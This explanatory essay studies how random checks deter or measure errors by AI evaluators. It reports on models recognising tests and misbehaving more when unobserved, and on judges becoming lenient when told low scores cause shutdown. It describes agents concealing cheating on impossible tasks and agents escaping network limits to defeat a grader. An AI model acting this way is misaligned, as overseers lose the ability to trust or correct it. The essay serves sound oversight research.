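If the evaluator recognizes 80 percent of checks, the penalty for a bad verdict has to be about five times as large to deter as much as it would if the evaluator recognized none. Reviewers also find that 4 percent of the verdicts they check are wrong, when the true share across all verdicts is almost 20 percent. Checking more verdicts does not correct that estimate. If reviewers checked 10 percent of verdicts, they would still find 4 percent of those wrong, while the true share would be 18.4 percent. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days and found this kind of bias in official air-quality records.

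An evaluator may also suspect a check when there is none. If it suspects one on 80 percent of checked items and 80 percent of unchecked items, its suspicion doesn't help it identify which items are checked. An item it thinks is unchecked still has a 2 percent chance of being checked, and the checked items are a fair sample of the rest. The damage therefore depends on how well the evaluator can distinguish checked items from unchecked ones.

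### How well models recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. After each record, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a real task or to assess the model.

AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more suspicious than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each of the three commercial developers scored highest with its newest model. OpenAI's models rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. All three companies have since released stronger models.

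Suppose that in an audit, a model's suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for tests and real items, and that it wrongly suspects 20 percent of real items. A model with an AUROC of 0.76 would then recognize about 56 percent of tests, and one with 0.89 about 81 percent. If 2 percent of items are tests, an item that looks real to the weaker model has a 1.1 percent chance of being a test, compared with 0.5 percent for the stronger model. To raise the stronger model's figure to 2 percent, the developer would have to make about 8 percent of items tests.

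These figures probably overstate what a model notices during ordinary work. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked models directly about testing, and they regard the result as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly. Their tests were also benchmark questions and staged scenarios, which differ from real work in ways that a routine review of a real verdict may not. The experiment does not show whether an evaluator can tell which of its own verdicts a person will review.

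Models can also distinguish tests from real use without saying so. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a simple classifier could tell the two apart using a model's internal activity, although nobody had trained the model to distinguish them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports the same for all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each.

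### Does recognition change behaviour?

Recognising a test does no harm if a model behaves the same way regardless. The most direct evidence that recognition changes behaviour comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Longterm Wiki, researchers suppressed internal features that seemed to represent suspicion that a scenario was fake. The model then mentioned being tested less often, and its rate of misbehaviour rose from 0 to between 1 and 9 percent. Suppressing such features may disturb other parts of a model's reasoning, so some of the increase could have another cause. Even so, the original rate of zero seems to understate how often the model would misbehave outside tests.

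A model can also behave worse in a test than in real use, since it may do something harmful if it thinks the scenario is fake and expects no real consequences. Developers therefore cannot assume that every test makes a model look better than it is.

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told three AI judge models that low scores would lead to the retraining or shutdown of the model under evaluation. Across 18,240 judgments, the judges became more lenient, and in the worst case flagged unsafe content 9.8 percentage points less often, a relative fall of about 30 percent. Where the judges wrote out their reasoning, they never mentioned these consequences. The experiment did not vary whether anyone would check the judges, so it supports only the more general point that judges respond to more than the text they are grading.

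### What developers report about their own models

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a technical report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew wide attention because the model often recognized tests. Fortune (2025) quotes the model telling safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues note that the share of cases in which the model said it suspected a test rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

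Anthropic decided not to publish full results from one set of tests for its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The model showed clear signs of recognizing all three scenarios, which involved blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real emergency of that kind (system card, quoted in Willison, 2025).

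Counting such remarks is a poor way to measure awareness. In UK AI Security Institute tests described in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80 percent of evaluations, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. Someone counting only the remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness that the models do not always put into words.

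### When do rare audits deter an agent that can hide things?

An agent that cannot recognize a check may still prepare for one by hiding what it has done. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, model an agent that chooses whether to break a rule and how much effort to put into concealing it. They find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions:

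- Evidence of the violation survives the agent's attempts to conceal it.
- The agent cannot learn before it acts whether an audit will happen.
- The developer can make the penalty as large as necessary, instead of only withholding the reward for the task.

Concealment changes the audit probability that the developer needs. Suppose an agent gains 10 from a violation and loses 100 if an audit exposes it. An audit always exposes an open violation, but the agent can give up 4 of its gain to conceal the violation so that an audit exposes it only a fifth of the time. If the probability of an audit is p, an open violation is worth 10 − 100p on average and a concealed one is worth 6 − 20p.

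| Audit probability | Value of open violation | Value of concealed violation | Agent's best choice | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7 | 5.4 | Violate openly | 3% |
| 10% | 0 | 4 | Violate and conceal | 2% |
| 31% | −21 | −0.2 | Comply | No violations |

Raising the audit rate from 3 to 10 percent reduces the share of violations that the developer catches. Gans and Holden prove that this can happen whenever stronger auditing leads the remaining violators to hide better. A falling catch rate may therefore mean that fewer agents misbehave, or that those who do are harder to catch.

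With a penalty of 1,000 instead of 100, an audit probability just above 3 percent would deter this agent. But if the agent could erase the evidence completely at a loss of 8, it would gain a net 2 from the violation whatever the audit probability or penalty. The developer would then have to protect the evidence, increase the agent's loss from erasing it, or reduce the agent's gain from the violation.

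Severe penalties also fail if the agent can find out who will be audited. Suppose the agent gains 10 from breaking the rule, the audit probability is p, and the agent can pay 1 to learn whether an audit is coming. Paying and then breaking the rule only when there is no audit is worth 10(1 − p) − 1, which is positive whenever p is below 90 percent. The size of the penalty makes no difference because the agent never breaks the rule when an audit is coming. Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable to this, since the agent gains most from advance knowledge when an audit is unlikely.

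Their third condition may be harder to meet than it looks. A developer can write any penalty into the training objective, but Gans and Holden acknowledge that a larger penalty doesn't necessarily change how the agent ranks its options. For example, dividing scores by a group's standard deviation cancels the extra size of a large penalty.

### What happened in July 2026

Gans and Holden apply their conditions to an incident in which AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The tests asked agents to exploit particular weaknesses and submit the answers they found. Many agents had already obtained the answers by unauthorized means, but they kept attacking other systems because they expected a check on how they had obtained them and wanted to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no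 such check.

The first condition held because evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. The other two failed. The agents expected at worst to be disqualified and lose the credit for the task, and those that believed they were already disqualified had nothing more to lose. OpenAI had also fixed the grader in advance, so the grader was worth investigating.

Most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. An agent that stopped would earn nothing, so an unauthorized attempt could not leave it worse off. Gans and Holden suggest giving credit for stopping. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model of training. In the model, 30 percent of tasks are impossible, and the monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating but only 10 percent of concealed cheating. After the developer starts penalizing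 the cheating it detects, the agent learns to work honestly on solvable tasks and cheat secretly on impossible ones. It learns to report honestly that a task is impossible only if the reward for doing so is high enough.

If success earns 1 and detected cheating earns nothing, concealed cheating is worth 0.9 − 0.03 = 0.87 with that model's costs. A correct report that a task is impossible would have to earn more than that. Such a large reward would create a temptation to call difficult tasks impossible, so the developer would need to check those reports too.

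### Drawing the sample after the work is done

The surest way to keep an evaluator from recognizing checks is to choose which verdicts to check after it has given them. The evaluator grades real work, and its verdict goes into a record that it cannot change. Ordinary software then draws a random sample for people to review. The item therefore contains no sign of whether it will be checked, so *r* is zero.

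Planted errors, like those in Rahman's scheme, are harder to disguise because somebody has to make them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that which model wrote a conversation explained 11 percent of the variation in how test-like it seemed to other models. Replacing up to the last nine messages of a real conversation did not remove this effect. They recommend testing a model with material from its own model family, and a developer who plants errors for an evaluator could do the same.

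A developer can compare the results of both kinds of check to look for signs that an evaluator can tell when it is being checked. If it misses 4 percent of planted errors but 20 percent of the errors that people find in a random sample of its past verdicts, it may be treating the planted errors differently, or those errors may just be easier to spot. The comparison is therefore useful only if the two sets of errors are about equally difficult.

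Uncertainty about tests can restrain an AI system even if the developer has no way to punish it. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a developer who tests a system before using it and hides from the system whether a task is real. Suppose a badly motivated system gains only by misbehaving on a real task, and the developer discards it if it misbehaves in a test. If it could recognize the test, it would pass and then misbehave on the real task. But if it cannot tell tests from real tasks and remembers nothing between them, it must misbehave with the same probability *x* each time. With one test, it succeeds with probability x(1 − x), which is at most 25 percent. With nine tests, its best chance is 3.9 percent, which requires misbehaving with a probability of 10 percent on each task.

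Even when reviewers draw the sample late, an evaluator can learn which kinds of work they review. If they look only at verdicts about computer code, it can learn that nobody checks its verdicts about essays, much as the model in Wang and colleagues' experiment may have learned to keep some answers just below an audit threshold. Every kind of verdict therefore needs some chance of review. Late sampling also doesn't help if the reviewer cannot recognize a bad verdict or the evaluator can alter the record.

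A late check also comes after the verdict has taken effect. People can still correct a wrong grade on an essay a week later, but if the verdict allowed an agent to delete a database or send confidential files to a stranger, they can only find out what went wrong. These decisions need a check before the agent acts, even if the evaluator can anticipate the check.

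## Do random checks of AI evaluators deter errors or only measure them?

A developer can check a random sample of an AI evaluator's verdicts to deter errors or to measure them. Checks deter errors if the evaluator makes fewer because of the consequences of being caught, and they measure errors if the results show how common errors are among the unchecked verdicts. The firm in Calvo and Wellisz's model uses checks only to deter, since its employees work because they expect to be checked and the firm learns nothing new from the results. Checks can measure errors even if the evaluator doesn't respond to being checked, provided that the sample is random and the checkers judge accurately.

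### Which AI systems can a check deter?

A fixed model, which its developer has stopped training, does not learn from a check. After a reviewer finds a wrong verdict, the model will keep making the same kind of mistake unless somebody changes the model or its instructions. The developer may replace the model because of what the check found, but the check has then worked as a measurement rather than a deterrent.

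Telling a fixed model about a punishment may not help either. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), AI agents lived in a simulated society with rules and sanctions, and the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Its profile told it to create conflict, and its written reasoning treated being reported as more conflict. The result depends mostly on one agent with an unusual instruction, but it shows that a sanction can deter a fixed model only if the model treats it as a loss.

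Checks can deter a model still in training because they change the scores used to train it. The model does not have to know about the checks or fear them. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentivized" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely. When training stops, the model keeps its habits, but later checks no longer strengthen them.

A fixed model might also reason that its developer will replace it if reviewers find too many errors. This would deter errors only if the model knew about the checks, worked out what they implied and preferred not to be replaced. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested the second condition by letting models choose between truthful and distorted reports under different audit rules. When the models saw the expected payoff of each report, they almost always chose the report with the highest payoff. When they saw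 only a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often, even when it had the highest expected payoff.

Developers cannot assume that telling a fixed evaluator about random checks will make it grade more carefully. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) found that mentioning a check had no consistent effect on whether models distorted information. A stated penalty may even backfire. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which more parents collected their children late after daycare centres introduced a fine. The parents saw the fine as a price for permission to be late.

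### How many checks does a measurement need?

Suppose reviewers check 300 random verdicts and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or just under 5 percent. The reviewers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. In general, *n* clean checks put the limit near 3/*n*. A single error among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6 percent.

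A set of 300 checks gives practically the same limit whether an evaluator has issued 100,000 verdicts or a billion, so the percentage of verdicts checked is a poor guide to how much the developer knows.

Showing that failures are rare takes far more checks. To show that an evaluator fails less than once in a million verdicts, reviewers would need about three million clean checks. At one minute each, these would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years for one person. The reviewers would also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly objected to one correct verdict in a thousand, they would raise about 3,000 false alarms and would have to find about three real errors among them. Missed errors also weaken the result. If reviewers recognize only half of the wrong verdicts, 300 clean checks put the upper limit on the error rate at 2 percent instead of 1.

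### How a few human labels correct many AI verdicts

Reviewers can learn more from each check by combining it with the AI evaluator's existing verdicts. Suppose the evaluator passes 9,000 of 10,000 answers, and people check a random 100. The evaluator passed 93 of those, but people find that five of the 93 are bad and that one of the seven it rejected is good, so they count 89 good answers in the sample.

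Using the human labels alone, the estimate would be 89 percent. But the evaluator passed 93 percent of this sample and only 90 percent of all answers, so the sample was probably a little easier than average. A better estimate starts from the evaluator's overall figure and adds the average correction:

90% + (89% − 93%) = 86%

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. In the example, the typical error of the estimate is about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the human labels alone. People would have to check about 168 answers to get the same error without the evaluator. If the evaluator's verdicts were unrelated to people's, the correction would add noise, though the estimate would still be right on average.

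People may prefer to check some verdicts more often than others. A doubly robust estimate allows for this by dividing each correction by the probability that the verdict would be checked, as in the training method described earlier. Suppose the evaluator is confident about 9,000 of its verdicts and doubtful about 1,000. People check 1 percent of the confident verdicts and 10 percent of the doubtful ones, and find one bad answer that the evaluator passed confidently and 20 that it passed with doubts. The confidently passed answer represents 100 bad answers and each of the other 20 represents ten, for a total of 300. This correction lowers the estimated number of good answers from 9,000 to 8,700.

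The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the audit probabilities or the predictions of what people would say are correct. A developer who draws the sample knows the audit probabilities, so a poor evaluator makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Rare checks add noise here, as they do in training. One more error found among the confident verdicts would have raised the estimate of bad answers from 300 to 400.

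*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that the error in an accuracy estimate depends heavily on how the checks are allocated. It grouped GPT-5.5's answers to an academic test by how confident the model was, and used 200 human labels to estimate the model's accuracy, which was 80.5 percent. The typical error was 2.5 points when each group was sampled in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when the same number of answers was checked in every group. A simple random sample of 200 would give a typical error of about 2.8 points, so proportional sampling was slightly better than not grouping the answers at all, and equal sampling was considerably worse.

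*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) obtained human-quality labels for 5 percent of answers and ranked systems with 94 percent accuracy, at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Its budget rule is to buy more of these labels whenever their share of the remaining uncertainty exceeds their share of the spending.

### Why not measure the evaluator's accuracy once?

Measuring an evaluator's error rates once and using them to correct all its later verdicts would take less work than repeated checks, but it can fail when the evaluator judges several AI agents. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) show why in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*. They cite an earlier analysis of web tasks in which three AI judges recognized 84 to 88 percent of successes when the record of the agent's actions was short, but only 18 to 48 percent when it was long.

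Suppose a judge recognizes 90 percent of successes on short tasks and 40 percent on long ones, and never passes a failure. A developer who measured its accuracy only on short tasks will divide every agent's pass rate by 0.9. An agent that succeeds on 60 percent of short tasks gets a pass rate of 54 percent, which the developer correctly converts back to 60. A better agent that succeeds on 70 percent of long tasks gets a pass rate of 28 percent, which the developer converts to 31, so the better agent still ranks lower after the correction.

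In a simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that this kind of correction had an average error of up to 24.5 percentage points and never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. Random human audits kept the average error below 0.3 points for every agent. In another simulation, where the judges' accuracy varied with the length and type of task, auditing a random 12 percent of the work gave a typical error of about 2 points. These simulations use artificial data, so the exact figures may not carry over to real agents. The argument for random audits does not depend on those figures, because a correction based on random audits is right on average, however inaccurate the judge, as long as the developer chooses the sample at random with known probabilities.

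*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle and adds a way to choose which verdicts people should check. The method audits most often where people's judgments are hardest to predict. If people would split evenly on one kind of answer and agree 99 percent of the time on another, it audits the first kind about five times as often. Every answer keeps some minimum chance of being audited.

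The method still gave valid results when Gao and colleagues made the AI judges biased, made their errors coincide, or made them all fail on the same 8 percent of items. In simulations, choosing items for human audit where the judges were uncertain worked about as well as choosing them uniformly, and choosing items where the judges disagreed worked markedly worse.

On real data, Gao and colleagues measured how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. They needed about 870 human labels to narrow the result to a range 10 percentage points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method. Both figures include the extra labels needed to let people check the results at any time and stop when satisfied. The agreement rate was about 62 percent, so a developer who fixed the sample size in advance and looked only once could get a range that narrow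 from about 360 human labels, without any AI judges.

That flexibility may still be worth its drawbacks, because people do look at results early. Ameur and colleagues simulated a developer who recalculated an ordinary 95 percent range after every one of 3,000 tasks. Only 53.5 percent of runs had the true value inside every range, compared with 99.5 percent using a method designed for repeated looks.

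Both methods assume that the human labels are correct. The guarantee for repeated looks at the results also requires a constant error rate, so results from before and after a model update can't be pooled. A model in training keeps changing, so the checks that deter its errors measure the error rate only of the version that was checked.

*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns when an AI judge probably agrees with people, and sends people the comparisons it is uncertain about. This may correct more verdicts per hour of human work than random checks would. But if the system is confidently wrong about some kind of answer, people may never see an example, and no weighting can correct for items that had no chance of being checked.

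### Checking every layer or only the final verdict

Suppose an answer passes through four AI evaluators, each of which reviews the verdict of the one before. People could check each layer separately and add up the four error rates. The final verdict can be wrong only if at least one layer makes a mistake, so its error rate cannot exceed that sum. People could also compare final verdicts with their own judgment of the original answer, which measures the whole chain at once. The table assumes that every check is clean.

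| What people check | Total checks | Limit on wrong final verdicts | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 verdicts per layer, with the four limits added | 1,200 | 4% | At least 80% |
| 1,751 verdicts per layer, with the four limits added | 7,004 | 1% | 95% |
| 300 verdicts per layer, with the results combined | 1,200 | 1% | 95% |
| 300 final verdicts | 300 | 1% | 95% |

Adding up the layers' error limits takes more evidence because each limit has its own chance of being wrong. If four limits each hold with 95 percent confidence, the confidence that all four hold may be only 80 percent. To restore 95 percent and keep the total error rate at 1 percent, people have to show with 98.75 percent confidence that each layer errs less than 0.25 percent of the time.

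Combining the results requires fewer checks. If the four error rates added up to more than 1 percent, there would be less than a 5 percent chance that all 1,200 checks found no errors. This still takes four times as many checks as looking at final verdicts.

The sum can also overstate the error rate, because later evaluators correct earlier ones. Suppose the first evaluator gets 5 percent of verdicts wrong, and each of three later evaluators corrects 80 percent of the wrong verdicts it receives but overturns 0.5 percent of the right ones. The share of wrong verdicts falls from 5 percent to 1.5 percent, then 0.79 percent, then 0.65 percent. Adding the four figures gives 7.9 percent, about twelve times the actual error rate of the final verdicts.

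Developers could instead estimate the combined miss rate by multiplying the rates for each layer, but this is unsafe without direct evidence that the layers fail independently. If each of four evaluators missed 3.2 percent of bad answers, and their misses were unrelated, only about one bad answer in a million would get past all four. About a hundred checks of each layer would then seem to establish what would otherwise take three million. But if one bad answer in a thousand gets past all four for the same reason, the true rate is at least a thousand times higher. Kohli's nine judges often made such shared mistakes.

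Checking final verdicts is therefore the better way to measure the chain, provided people can judge the original answer. If they cannot, they may still be able to check a single step, such as whether an evaluator quoted a source correctly. Layer-by-layer checks also show which evaluator to repair or, during training, which one to penalize.

### Why an auditor may stop looking

Deterrence can weaken itself when the auditor is also a model in training. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the solver wrote computer programs and the auditor looked for bugs. The auditor could flag a program by writing a test that the program should fail, or stay silent. Under one fixed set of rewards, the auditor gained 1 for catching a bug, lost 1 for a false alarm, and gained 0.05 for staying silent about a correct program. It lost nothing for staying silent about a wrong one.

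If an auditor estimates a 40 percent chance that a program is wrong, flagging it has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, while staying silent has an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. As the solver improves, more programs fall into the range where silence has the higher expected reward, and the auditor learns to flag fewer of them. Around the middle of the run, the auditor stayed silent 99.7 percent of the time, so the solver's remaining errors went uncaught.

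To prevent this, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards after every 150 training steps, based on how well the pair performed on separate problems. With the controller, the share of wrong programs on held-out problems fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent. The share stayed close to 60 percent under two fixed sets of rewards and when the solver trained alone. On 400 problems from another collection, LiveCodeBench, it was 56.8 percent with the controller and 84 percent under one of the fixed sets.

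Much of this improvement came from declining to answer. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the final solver to attempt every held-out problem, 58 percent of its programs failed. The solver had learned fairly well which problems to avoid, since it got 86 percent of the problems it would have declined wrong when forced to answer them. Declining such problems is useful if a wrong program does more harm than no program, but on LiveCodeBench the solver declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall than the solver trained with fixed rewards.

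Each result comes from a single training run. The researchers also ran every program against real tests to calculate the rewards, so the experiment does not show whether sparse checks would be enough.

### What hidden random review guarantees

For work that no program can test, Agarwal and colleagues propose that a trusted judge, who could be a person, check every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of the rest. Software draws the sample in secret after both the answering model and the auditor have finished. If the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, both models can lose points, so the auditor risks a penalty when it leaves an error unflagged.

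The random review gives every answer some chance of reaching the judge, whatever the auditor does, but it does not guarantee that the solver gains by being honest. Suppose the solver gains 1 from a bad answer and loses 10 if the judge rejects its work. The judge rejects 90 percent of the bad answers it sees and 5 percent of the good ones, and 2 percent of unflagged answers get a random review. The last column shows how much more the solver loses on average from a bad answer than from a good one.

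| Auditor's behaviour | Bad answers the judge sees | Good answers the judge sees | Extra penalty for a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 60% of bad answers and 5% of good ones | 60.8% | 6.9% | 5.44 |
| Never flags anything | 2% | 2% | 0.17 |
| Flags 60% of good answers and no bad ones | 2% | 60.8% | −0.12 |

At a penalty of 10, only the useful auditor makes bad answers unprofitable. With the silent auditor, the penalty would have to be about 59. With the perverse auditor, good answers lose more than bad ones, and a larger penalty widens the gap.

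Random checks can measure errors in all three cases. If the auditor never flags anything and the solver produces 15,000 answers, the judge sees about 300 at random, enough to estimate the share of bad answers after allowing for the judge's own mistakes. Reviewing 2 percent of answers can therefore reveal a problem even when that is too few to deter it. Agarwal and colleagues analysed this scheme mathematically but did not test it.

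### Dividing a fixed budget of checks

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), runs separate audits for the two purposes. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. It aims its other audits at suspicious returns to recover money, and does not use them for that estimate.

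An AI developer faces the same choice. Suppose an evaluator has issued 100,000 verdicts, of which 2,000 are wrong, and people can check 1,000. Software marks 1,000 verdicts as suspicious, and 400 of those are wrong.

| How people use 1,000 checks | Errors found | What they learn about the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All on suspicious verdicts | 400 | It is at least 0.4% |
| All at random | About 20 | About 2%, give or take 0.9 points |
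| 700 on suspicious verdicts and 300 on the rest, at random within each group | About 285 | About 2%, give or take 1.4 points |

Henderson and colleagues used IRS data to test ways of combining targeted and random audits. Auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered a lot of money but gave a badly biased estimate of total underpayment. Adding even a few random audits greatly reduced the bias. Their own method gives riskier returns a higher chance of an audit and then weights the results. It recovered about as much money as the other methods and removed the bias, but its estimates varied more.

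Extra checks on suspicious verdicts correct individual mistakes, but they can deter others only if the evaluator is still being trained. Li and colleagues found such deterrence with targeted audits of cheating. But a model may learn to avoid verdicts that look suspicious, and under the split in the table, an error outside the suspicious group has only a 0.3 percent chance of being caught.

Making a larger share of the checks random reduces that problem and improves the measurement. *How Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* calculates the most advantageous report in 600 simulated cases. When the chance of an audit depended entirely on the report, hiding information was the best strategy in 26 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the scoring rule. When every report had at least a 10 percent chance of an audit, whatever it said, honesty was the best strategy in 98.4 percent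 of cases.

The right division of the budget between deterrence and measurement also changes as errors become rarer. If training reduced the error rate from 2 percent to 0.02 percent, 300 random checks would probably find no errors, but they would also find none more than half the time if the rate were still 0.2 percent. Showing that the rate had fallen to 0.02 percent would take about 15,000 checks with no errors, so a developer whose deterrence succeeds may need to move more of the budget to measurement.
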